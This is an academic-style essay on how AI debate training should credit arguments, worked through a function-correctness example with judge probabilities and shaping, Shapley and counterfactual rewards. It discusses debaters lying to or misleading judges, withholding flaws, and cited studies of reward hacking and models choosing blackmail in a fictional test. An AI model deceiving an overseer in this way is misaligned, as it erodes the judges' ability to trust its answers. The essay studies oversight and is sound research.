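# Crediting arguments in AI debate whose value lies in the responses they draw out

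## How debate and step-by-step supervision pay for arguments

Debate is a method of training and overseeing AI models. Two models argue about a question before a judge, and training rewards them according to the judge's verdict. The judge is a person or a weaker model and may be unable to answer the question alone. Supporters hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. But some arguments that inform the judge are themselves mistaken, and it isn't obvious how training should reward them.

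A small example shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob are language models debating whether a short computer function works on every input. Alice says that it does, and this is correct. Bob objects that the function fails on the empty list. The objection is wrong, and Alice replies by pointing to the guard clause, a line at the top of the function that catches an empty list and returns before the rest of the code runs. The judge had missed that line. Suppose that the judge's probability that Alice is right moves as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

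| Point in the exchange | Judge's probability that Alice is right |
|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0.50 |
| After Alice's opening | 0.60 |
| After Bob's objection | 0.45 |
| After Alice's reply | 0.90 |
| If Bob stays silent and the exchange ends there | 0.60 |
| If the transcript keeps Alice's reply but not Bob's objection | 0.85 |

Bob's false objection initially moves the judge 0.15 further from the truth. But it also draws out a reply that Alice would not otherwise have given (an elicited reply), and because of that reply the judge ends 0.30 closer to the truth, at 0.90 instead of 0.60. Should training encourage Bob to make objections like this one, discourage them, or do neither?

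### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the game in five steps. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Training works by self-play, as in programs that learn Go. One model can take both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

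The method assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support this assumption with an equilibrium argument and an analogy to complexity theory, but leave experiments to test whether it holds for real judges.

Their own example contains a useful mistake. Someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) uses the same exchange and notes that the passport objection seems to win the debate until Bob replies. Alice loses, but her mistaken objection led Bob to give the judge a fact about passports that anyone planning the trip would want to know.

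In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. As Alice, the model writes a solution, and as Bob, it reads the solution and writes a critique. A smaller Gemini model, whose weights stay fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice wins, based on the correctness of Alice's final answer, not the quality of the reasoning. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of votes in Alice's favour, and Bob's is $1-r$, so the rewards are constant-sum and always total 1. In a longer version, Alice also writes a rebuttal, which receives the same reward as the opening solution.

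If the judge's votes follow the probabilities in the table, this scheme gives Alice an average reward of 0.90 for each turn and Bob 0.10. Bob would have received 0.40 if he had stayed silent, so making the only objection that helped the judge lowered his reward by 0.30. (The critic in this set-up always writes something, so the closest Bob could come to silence is agreeing with Alice, which might give him less than 0.40.)

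### The credit assignment problem

A rule that turns the result of an exchange into a reward for each move or each debater is a credit rule. Debate needs one because it inherits an old problem from reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The quantity that such training tries to maximise is the expected return. In the notation of Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the return from time $t$ is

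$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

Here $R(S_k, A_k)$ is the reward for taking action $A_k$ in situation $S_k$, and $T$ is the end of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a debate, all the reward comes with the verdict. With $\gamma = 1$, Alice's opening and her reply have the same return, 0.90, although the opening moved the judge by 0.10 and the reply by 0.45. A move's return depends on everything that followed it, so it doesn't separate what the move contributed from what merely came after. Marvin Minsky raised the problem of how to divide credit for a success among the decisions behind it in 1961, writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

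Training can make some progress without an answer. Over many debates, moves that tend to come before wins become more common and others become rarer. Kenton and colleagues also hold an exchange fixed up to a randomly chosen turn and sample several versions of that turn, so that differences in reward between the versions can't come from anything earlier. This helps less when the signal is cruder and the episode is longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then acts correctly dozens of times. If the task fails, a reward for the whole episode penalises all of those actions equally.

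Researchers have not agreed on a definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues treat credit assignment as learning how much an action influences an outcome. They review several ways of measuring influence but do not say which one defines credit. They also leave out settings with more than one agent, which include debate. This omission matters in the example, where Bob's move helped through Alice's response. Zhang examined 42 credit methods in full and found that only seven explicitly dealt with one agent's action changing what another agent does later.

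### Scoring each step

Process supervision avoids part of the problem by having a person or a model score each step of a piece of reasoning, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final result.

The usual reason for supervising steps is that a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two models on grade-school mathematics. One learned from whether its final answers were correct, and the other learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Their error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitator. But when human raters checked the solutions with correct answers, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's and 11.4% of the imitator's. The raters often disagreed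 (the outcome-trained model's figure is 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if only one did), but other outcome-trained models in the study showed the same weakness.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked on harder mathematics with far more data, about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step, and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. It picked better than a model trained on final answers alone. They argue that step labels make it easier to assign credit because they show where a solution went wrong, whereas a model trained only on final answers has to infer the location. Step scoring has since become a research programme, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as a loop in which models generate step data, researchers train scorers on it, and the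 scorers help to produce better data.

These step-by-step methods were developed for a single author writing a single solution, and their labelling rules reflect that. Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first incorrect step. Both rules make sense when later steps build on earlier ones, but in a debate the move after a mistake may repair it. If either rule is applied mechanically to the example, Bob's objection is the first mistake, so Alice's reply, the best move in the exchange, is labelled incorrect or not labelled at all.

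Better conventions could fix that. A more serious problem is that the judge may not be able to score individual moves at all. Irving and colleagues considered a version of debate with a fresh pair of agents at each step, in which the judge decides who won each pair. An agent at step seven would then have no reason to defend a misstatement that another agent made at step two. But the judge would have to evaluate statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than deciding who won the whole debate. They note that an amateur can count the score at the end of a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. In the example, the judge who believed Bob at 0.45 would presumably have scored the objection as sound.

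### Deletion and replay

Measuring what a move contributed requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The simplest data don't allow this comparison. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to check whether a debate is settling down, which would yield the first four rows of the table. Experimenters more often ask only before and after the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two statements was correct, showed them a debate, and asked again. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These figures measure the change over the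 whole debate, so they can't be used to work out how much each of its six turns contributed.

For a single move there are two comparisons, and they can give very different answers.

A deletion counterfactual cuts the move from the transcript, leaves the later moves as they were, and shows the result to a judge. In the example, the judge ends at 0.85, so the objection is worth 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A replay counterfactual removes the move and reruns the exchange from that point. Alice, with nothing to answer, never mentions the guard clause, and the judge ends at 0.60, so the objection is worth 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Deletion gives Bob almost no credit because it keeps Alice's reply, as if she would have mentioned the guard clause without his objection.

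Research on single models' reasoning faces the same choice. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) measures how much a reasoning step matters by replacing it with a corrupted version and letting the model continue from there, which it explicitly distinguishes from "a simple deletion test". In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the difference is large by inserting sentences into models' reasoning to steer them away from blackmail in a fictional scenario. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from other contexts changed the outcome very little, while sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A debate transcript with the objection cut out resembles the hand-edited reasoning, because Alice's reply answers a complaint that nobody made, and she would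 probably never have written it. The analogy is loose, since Macar and colleagues studied one model reasoning rather than two competing, but it gives some reason to distrust deletion when later moves depend heavily on the missing one.

Replay takes much more computation than deletion. Deletion needs one more reading by the judge, whereas Macar and colleagues ran 100 fresh continuations for each sentence they studied. Removed material also tends to come back. In their experiments, a model often restated an idea a few sentences after the researchers removed it, and they had to resample repeatedly to keep it out. If Bob is kept from raising the empty-list objection at one turn, he might raise it at the next, and the replay would then show hardly any difference even though the objection was decisive.

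Then there is the matter of what replaces the missing move. Zhang writes credit as a contrast, which in simplified form is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a']$$

where $R$ is the result, $a$ is the actual move and $a'$ is a stand-in, with the rest of the exchange running on under stated conditions. The figure of 0.30 takes silence as the stand-in. If Bob would otherwise have asked an honest question about the empty list, Alice might have given the same reply, and the false objection would deserve little credit for it. Zhang's point is that each choice of stand-in and continuation defines a different quantity, so that a number called "credit" means little until someone states the choice.

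*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) provides tools for questions such as how much of the 0.30 passed through Alice. It builds on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which defined the effect that an action has only through chosen agents. In one case, a simulated clinician treats a patient together with an AI assistant. Overriding the assistant at one step would have raised the chance of successful treatment to 82%. The method attributes 45.6% of that effect to what the clinician and the assistant would have done afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition.

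The same exercise gives two different answers for Bob's objection, depending on whether Alice's reply is held in or out of the transcript. With the reply in throughout, the objection itself adds 0.05 and the reply accounts for the other 0.25 (0.85 − 0.60). With the reply out, the objection itself does harm (0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15), and adding the reply then contributes 0.45. Both splits sum to 0.30, but they disagree about whether the objection, apart from the reply, was good or bad for the judge. Triantafyllou and colleagues found more generally that an action's effect through later agents and its effect when those agents' actions stay as they were need not add up to the total. Here those effects are 0.25 and −0.15, which sum to 0.10 rather than 0.30. Choosing carefully what to hold fixed can make the parts sum correctly, but it doesn't make either split the true one.

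### Three questions about payment

Three questions about credit are easy to confuse: which moves helped, who should be rewarded, and what a reward will lead the debaters to do next time.

Bob's objection helped, judging by a comparison with a replay in which it is replaced with silence, but that doesn't mean Bob should be rewarded. His objection was wrong, and it helped by prompting Alice to supply the fact that convinced the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever said "the most useful true thing", and by that standard Bob has no claim to a reward. One could answer that Alice had the guard clause available from the start and left it out until challenged, so giving her all the credit rewards an incomplete opening.

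Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent whether or not the reward is deserved, so the practical question is which behaviour a reward will encourage. Under the constant-sum reward, Bob gets 0.40 for silence, 0.10 for an objection that Alice answers, and 0.55 for one that she fails to answer. Objecting therefore raises Bob's expected reward only if Alice fails more than two times in three. A well-trained Bob who expects a good reply will drop the objection, and the judge will stay at 0.60. Giving Bob the 0.30 would keep the objection coming, but it might also teach Bob to make objections that a quick check would have shown to be false.

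Four approaches to this problem are worth taking seriously. Verdict-only reward scores each debater only on the judge's final decision, so which moves win has to be discovered through training. Counterfactual credit rewards a move by the difference between the result with it and the result without it. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, treats the result as a joint product and credits each contributor with its average added value over all the orders in which the contributors could have arrived. The last approach rewards each step for its own soundness, as a process reward model would, regardless of its effect on the judge or the responses it drew from the other side.

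## The case for rewarding only the verdict

Verdict-only reward needs just a decision or a probability from the judge at the end of the exchange. Its supporters can accept that Bob's false objection helped the judge and still refuse to reward him for it. They can argue that ordinary training already gives a move credit for the replies it draws out, and that when both debaters play well, Alice explains the guard clause before anyone mentions the empty list, so Bob's objection isn't needed.

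### Credit for later replies

With a discount factor of 1, a verdict three turns later counts in full towards a move's return. Suppose Bob's objection had led Alice to contradict her own opening, and the judge's confidence in her side had dropped to 0.20. Bob would have received 0.80, even though Alice's reply caused the drop. Verdict-only reward therefore does reward elicited replies, but it rewards the debater whose side they help, and in the actual debate the reply about the guard clause helped Alice.

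A designer could also pay the debaters turn by turn. Let $p_t$ be the judge's probability that Alice is right after turn $t$, and pay Alice the change $p_t - p_{t-1}$ at every turn, whoever spoke. The intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1}) = p_T - p_0$$

In the example, the rewards are 0.10, −0.15 and 0.45. They add up to 0.40, which is the judge's final probability of 0.90 minus the starting probability of 0.50. Alice cannot change the starting probability, so whatever maximises the sum also maximises the final probability. Bob receives the same rewards with the signs reversed.

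This is a case of potential-based shaping. A potential is a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and the shaping reward for going from situation $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In debate, Alice's potential can be the judge's probability, set to zero once the exchange is over. Her reward for the last turn is then the verdict, 0.90, minus the potential just before it, 0.45. The difference is what her reply added. So rewarding each change in the judge's probability is the same as the verdict reward plus shaping, and it encourages the same play.

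That proof covers one agent, and a debate has two. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended it to games in which each player has its own reward and its own potential. They proved that such shaping does not change the Nash equilibria (sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), and that no other form of added reward preserves the equilibria in every game. Shaping is useful because it helps with learning. Wiewiora (2011) showed that a learner whose initial estimates include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards, so shaping acts as a head start.

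All of this requires a move's credit to include later changes as well as the immediate one. Bob's objection moves the judge 0.15 his way, and Alice's reply then moves the judge 0.45 back. The objection's return is therefore −0.30, so Bob would have done 0.30 better by staying silent. If training counted only the immediate change, Bob would earn 0.15 for misleading the judge and lose nothing when Alice corrected the error. The theorems don't cover that truncated rule. They also describe only the best strategies, so shaping could still change the result of a training run that stops before reaching them.

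### Bob's interest and the judge's

Under constant-sum reward, then, Bob keeps quiet because the reply he would draw out counts against him, not because of delay. Let $q$ be the chance that Alice answers the objection well. If Bob objects, his expected reward is $0.10q + 0.55(1-q)$, and the judge's expected probability of the truth is $0.90q + 0.45(1-q)$.

| Chance of a good answer | Bob's expected reward if he objects (0.40 if silent) | Judge's expected probability of the truth (0.60 if Bob is silent) |
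|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The judge gains from the objection only when $q$ is above one third, where Bob no longer gains from it. Bob's reward is one minus the judge's probability that Alice is right. When Alice is right, that is one minus the judge's probability of the truth, so whatever Bob gains the judge loses, and no choice of numbers would make the objection good for both.

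Without the guard clause, the function does fail on the empty list, and Alice is wrong. Bob's reward follows the same formula but now equals the probability the judge assigns to the truth. Both are 0.40 if Bob stays silent, rise to 0.55 if he objects and Alice has no convincing answer, and fall to 0.10 if he objects and she bluffs successfully. Bob will object when he thinks the chance of a successful bluff is below one in three, which is also exactly when objecting helps the judge on average.

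So the verdict makes Bob a well-motivated critic of wrong answers and a badly motivated critic of right ones. I​f only one of those could be had, a designer would want the first, because wrong answers are the ones that most need a critic. And nobody has to tell Bob which kind he is facing. A convincing answer should be easier to find when there is a guard clause to point to, so Bob's estimate of $q$ will tend to be high when Alice is right and low when she is wrong. (Debate as a whole rests on a similar assumption.)

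The exact opposition depends on measuring the judge's accuracy in the same units as the reward. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the objection to a right answer helps the judge only when $q$ is above about 0.415. When $q$ is between one third and about 0.415, the objection hurts both Bob and the judge.

It also depends on Bob having to oppose Alice. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, including the same answer, and count it as an advantage that the rules don't require either debater to fool the judge. Under those rules, if Bob had seen the guard clause, he could agree that the function works and try to win by explaining why better than Alice did. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained can't gain by agreeing, because its reward is always one minus Alice's.

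A further defence is that the judge's confidence in a particular debate may not matter much. The trained model can answer questions without a debate, so training only has to reward right answers more than wrong ones. It does so in the example, where a right Alice whom Bob leaves alone gets 0.60 and a wrong Alice who can't answer Bob's objection gets 0.45. If Bob always objected and a right Alice always answered, the gap would be 0.45 instead of 0.15. Bob's silence therefore cuts the incentive to a third of its size but doesn't reverse it. This makes training substantially less efficient, since detecting a gap a third as large takes roughly nine times as many debates if the noise is the same.

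### Would Alice explain without being asked?

The most important reply in favor of verdict-only reward is that the possibility of a false objection can be enough to draw out the useful information, even if nobody makes the objection. Early in training, Alice often fails to answer Bob's false objection about the empty list, so she loses debates over it. Openings that mention the guard clause lose fewer debates, so training makes them more common. Bob then gains nothing from the objection and stops making it, but the judge still hears about the guard clause.

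The numbers give this some support. If Alice omits the guard clause and Bob doesn't object, she gets 0.60. If she explains it in her opening, the judge might end at about 0.85, the figure for a transcript that keeps her explanation without the objection, assuming the explanation works as well in the opening as it does later. Alice gains 0.25, and the judge ends only 0.05 lower than if Bob had objected and she had answered. She has this incentive even without any threat from Bob, whose main contribution is to expose which omissions matter.

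But the threat fades long before Alice answers reliably, because Bob does better by staying silent once she answers well more than one time in three. After that, her only incentive to explain is her own 0.25 gain, and training can reinforce an opening that mentions the guard clause only if she happens to produce one. Irving and colleagues raise a related concern that unstable training might produce agents that learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves, and then lose to an occasional dishonest opponent.

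The opening also needs enough room. The empty list is one of many things that could go wrong with a function, along with negative numbers, duplicate entries and inputs too large for memory. An opening that dealt with all of them would be long, and the judge might lose track of it. This is in tension with the original argument for debate, that the exchange can be short because the debaters follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments. If Alice has to pre-empt every objection, her opening must cover the branches that Bob's choice was supposed to make unnecessary. The reply seems to work well for questions with a few obvious worries and badly for questions with hundreds.

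The judge also has to take in the explanation. This judge overlooked the guard clause in the code and could overlook it again in the middle of an opening. An objection directs the judge's attention to a particular line. If the judge skims past the explanation, the probability stays near 0.60 and the loss is closer to 0.30 than to 0.05.

A more sophisticated judge could learn something from Bob's silence. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice makes a claim about a pixel and Bob doesn't spend his own pixel to refute it, he has in effect conceded it. Suppose Bob objects to nine in ten wrong answers and one in ten right ones. A judge who knew this and thought Alice's answer had a 0.60 probability of being right should raise that to about 0.93 when Bob says nothing.

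Silence now gets Bob 0.07, less than the 0.10 he gets for an objection that Alice answers, so he has a reason to start making false objections again. As he makes more of them against right answers, his silence becomes weaker evidence for Alice. With the other numbers fixed, he becomes indifferent between objecting and staying silent when silence also leaves the judge at 0.90. Either way, the judge ends up about as well informed as in the original exchange, without Bob receiving a bonus. This is probably the best result that verdict-only reward can achieve in the example, but it requires a judge who knows how often this particular Bob objects. A person who has just met the debaters doesn't know that, and a model whose weights stay fixed can't learn it from watching Bob change over training.

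### When honest debaters win

The appeal to good play raises the question of when good play leads to the truth. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this with a deliberately simple model. The world is an endless list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the question asks for the value of some function $f$ of those features. Both debaters know the whole list. Each states a number, $a_1$ or $a_2$, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time for $N$ rounds. The judge updates correctly on what they reveal and arrives at an estimate $\hat f$. The first debater's reward is

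$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's is $-u_1$, so each wants the judge's estimate to be close to its own answer and far from the other's.

If the answer depends on no more than $N$ features, where $N$ is the number of rounds, either debater can reveal all of them alone, whatever the other does, so a debater can't gain by defending a false answer. With one more relevant feature, this guarantee disappears. For some questions the error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst case, and for others it averages one half. This makes the worry about room precise. It also suggests that verdict-only reward is safest when an honest debater can make the whole case without help, and so doesn't need elicited replies.

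One of their difficult cases closely resembles Bob's objection. They add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate falls to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn revealing the fix, which returns the estimate to where it was. The judge has gained nothing, and the honest debater has one fewer turn for everything else. In a worse version, answering a single objection takes several turns. The running example turns out better because Alice's reply filled a real gap in the judge's understanding. Drawing out a reply can help the judge or merely stall the debate, depending on what the judge already understood, which Bob may not know.

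Kovařík and Carey also suggest that experimenters check whether reversing the order in which the debaters argue makes a large difference to their rewards. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The example looks sensitive to order, since ending on Bob's objection instead of Alice's reply lowers the judge's probability from 0.90 to 0.45. Order doesn't matter when the arguments are statistically independent pieces of evidence, because each then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against) by a fixed amount. But Alice's reply shifts the log-odds by about 1.33 when the objection is absent and by about 2.40 when it is present.

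The model leaves out false statements, on the grounds that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check and penalise it. So the model can represent a Bob who truthfully mentions something alarming about the function, but not one who falsely says the function fails.

Other work has strengthened the equilibrium argument. The original complexity-theory version assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computation, so winning might require a brute-force search that no real model could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that don't need this assumption. For a problem that takes $T$ steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows. The honest debater succeeds even if the liar has unlimited computation. The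 problem must have a written chain of reasoning that people could verify given enough time, which is true of Alice's function but perhaps not of the choice of a holiday. These results prove that a successful honest strategy exists, but experiments with trained debaters are needed to test whether training on verdicts will find it.

### A scoring rule that makes conceding attractive

Under constant-sum reward, a losing debater has no reason to stop, because conceding earns nothing and continuing offers at least a slim chance of confusing the judge. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposed a different scoring rule. One model makes a proposal, and the two debaters then take turns until neither has more to say or the exchange stops at random. After each turn, the judge considers the new argument as if no reply would follow. A debater whose argument seems to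 defeat the previous one gets +1, and the opponent gets −2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0.

In Demski's illustration, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One model suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a building that doesn't allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office. The second model concedes when the first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts.

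The penalty is 2 because a penalty of 1 would give a beaten debater a reason to lie instead of conceding. Suppose the debater can make one more argument, which is convincing but false, and which the opponent would certainly refute if the exchange continued. If the exchange stops with probability $p$ after each turn, a penalty of 1 gives the false argument an expected value of $1-(1-p) = p$, which is always better than the 0 for conceding. With a penalty of 2, the value is $1-2(1-p) = 2p-1$, which is negative as long as the exchange is more likely to continue than to stop. Demski also wanted the scores to accumulate, so that a debater who has already lied has no extra reason to keep lying. This scoring changes the game because the total depends on how the exchange goes, whereas the rewards from potential-based shaping add up to the same total regardless when $\gamma=1$.

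Demski's rule does little to encourage useful mistakes. In the kitten exchange, the objection about pets drew out the fact about Sally, and both models finished on −1. Bob and Alice would also finish on −1 if the judge counted the empty-list objection as one apparent defeat and Alice's answer as another. Ignoring random stops, Bob's expected score for objecting is $1-2q$, where $q$ is Alice's chance of answering, so he objects when $q$ is below one half. The constant-sum threshold was one third, so in this example Demski's rule would produce somewhat more false objections, including some that help the judge on average. But under both rules, Bob stays silent if he expects a good answer.

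Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised several objections in the comments. In an ordinary debate, a liar doesn't win just by continuing to argue. If honest arguments eventually reach a point that no false argument can convincingly answer, honesty is already the best strategy under constant-sum reward. Demski's rule could also make matters worse. If the first debater lies, the second might concede instead of refuting the lie, to avoid losing 2 points to another convincing lie. By the same arithmetic as before, honest refutation is the better choice only if the liar's chance of finding another convincing lie is below one half, which Demski agreed was a high bar. Shah's most general objection was that if every argument, true or false, has a convincing answer, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

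Demski later added a note to the post conceding that it gives little argument for preferring scores that aren't constant-sum. The remaining disagreement was more about training than equilibrium. Demski suspected that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find than honest refutations. If so, a debater might settle into honesty before finding those lies. This seems testable in experiments, but it doesn't support the 2-to-1 penalty in particular.

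The post also quotes an argument by Vojtěch Kovařík for keeping the debaters' interests fully opposed. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the debater's chance of winning by 5% but brings a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if confusion means a draw, but may keep quiet if it means both sides lose. More generally, once the total reward can vary, the debaters have to weigh exposing each other's flaws against keeping the total high. The same problem arises with any bonus for Bob's useful objection that doesn't come out of Alice's reward. This is one of the better reasons to tolerate Bob's silence about a right answer, even though it leaves the judge less confident, because a shared interest in the total could also discourage objections to wrong answers.

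### Paying advocates by the decision

Economists reached a similar arrangement while studying how to motivate people to look for evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered a decision-maker who can't verify the information that agents supply and so has to pay them according to the decision. A debate judge who can pick a winner but can't score individual moves is in much the same position.

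*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains why such a decision-maker would hire two opposed advocates. The choice is between two changes, A and B, and the status quo. Evidence for only one change leads to that change. Evidence for both cancels out and leads to the status quo, as does no evidence. A single agent who has found evidence for A therefore has little reason to look for evidence for B, since finding it would leave the agent no better off than having done nothing. Two agents, one paid when A is chosen and the other when B is, don't have this problem. Bob's role in debate has the same justification, because a lone Alice has no reason to search for the flaw in her own function.

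Beniers and colleagues then let the search run over two periods and found a weakness. Suppose the advocate for A finds evidence in the first period. Evidence for B can now at most return the decision to the status quo. The decision-maker would want that if the case for B is real, but an advocate paid only for B stops looking. To keep the search going, the decision-maker has to pay at least $K/\hat{x}$ for the status quo as well, where $K$ is the cost of searching and $\hat{x}$ is the chance of finding something in the second period. This is expensive because an advocate can sometimes collect the payment without searching. Having the advocates search in turn is cheaper, since the second one's pay can depend on what the first has found, but it makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

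The same weakness would appear in a debate that rewarded only winning. If the judge's probability for Alice is 0.95 and Bob knows of a real flaw that would lower it to 0.75, revealing the flaw doesn't win him the debate. If his reward is instead one minus the judge's probability, revealing it raises his reward from 0.05 to 0.25, so verdict-only reward works better with a graded verdict than with a bare decision. However, the economic case for advocates doesn't extend to the false objection. Beniers and colleagues assume that agents can neither forge nor conceal evidence, so an advocate in their model can fail to look for the truth but can't claim, as Bob can, to have found a fault that isn't there.

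## The case for paying each move for the difference it made

Under verdict-only reward, Bob loses 0.30 for an objection that brought the judge 0.30 closer to the truth, whereas counterfactual credit would give him 0.30. Let $G$ be the probability the judge finally assigns to the correct answer. Counterfactual credit applies Zhang's contrast to $G$. It is the expected value of $G$ after the move minus its expected value after a stand-in such as silence, where the later speakers respond to whichever of the two they hear.

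The penalty becomes a reward because $G$ now measures the judge's accuracy, which Bob can raise by losing the argument. If $G$ were Bob's own constant-sum reward, the same subtraction would still give a penalty, 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30.

This gives Bob better incentives when Alice is right. Objecting now raises his expected reward whenever her chance of answering well is above one third, which is exactly when he would stay quiet under verdict-only reward. When Alice is wrong, his incentives don't change, because the judge's accuracy equals his old reward.

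Computing $G$ requires knowing the correct answer, and nobody knows it for the questions debate is meant for, which the judge can't settle alone. A designer could train on questions with known answers and hope that the habits debaters learn carry over to the rest, or could measure the difference a move makes to something other than the truth.

### From difference rewards to a learned baseline

The idea comes from work on teams of simple learning agents. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies networks in which each router learns where to send its traffic. If every router minimises the cost of its own packets, the whole network can perform worse. In the paper's road-traffic example, six travellers split evenly between two routes, and each has a cost of 83. After a new connecting road opens, each traveller takes whichever route is now best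 for them, and each traveller's cost rises to 92.

Their remedy was to pay each agent the difference between the result for the whole system and the result with that agent's contribution blanked out:

$$\text{WLU}_\sigma(\zeta) = G(\zeta) - G(\text{CL}_\sigma(\zeta))$$

Here $\zeta$ is the full history of the system, and $\text{CL}_\sigma$ replaces the part labelled $\sigma$ with a fixed value such as zero. They called this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived. If the agent's choice can't affect the second term, any choice that raises its payment raises $G$ by the same amount. In their simulations, shortest-path routing had costs per packet up to 32% higher than algorithms based on this theory.

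Rewarding every agent with $G$ itself would align their interests equally well. The subtraction helps because $G$ also depends on everything the other agents do, which makes it hard for one agent to learn what its own choice contributed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the subtraction as removing some of this noise and leaving the signal.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the idea to neural networks. They started from the difference reward

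$$D^a = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a))$$

where $s$ is the situation, $\mathbf{u}$ is the set of actions that all the agents take at once, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is that set without agent $a$'s action, and $c^a$ is a default action for $a$. This has two practical problems. Each agent's reward needs its own extra simulation, and it's often unclear what the default should be. Their method, known as COMA, trains a network to estimate $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$, the expected return after the joint action, and compares the action taken with an average over the agent's possible actions:

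$$b_a = \sum_{v}\pi_a(v\mid\tau_a)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},v)), \qquad A_a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - b_a$$

Here $b_a$ is the average and $A_a$ is the agent's credit. The weight $\pi_a(v\mid\tau_a)$ is the probability that agent $a$ would choose action $v$ given what it has seen so far ($\tau_a$), so the default is what the agent usually does.

Subtracting this average, the baseline, doesn't change what the agents learn to do in expectation. Policy-gradient training multiplies each action's credit by $\nabla\log\pi$, the direction that makes the action more likely. A baseline $b$ that is the same for all of the agent's actions contributes

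$$\sum_u \pi(u)\,\nabla\log\pi(u)\,b = b\,\nabla\sum_u\pi(u) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

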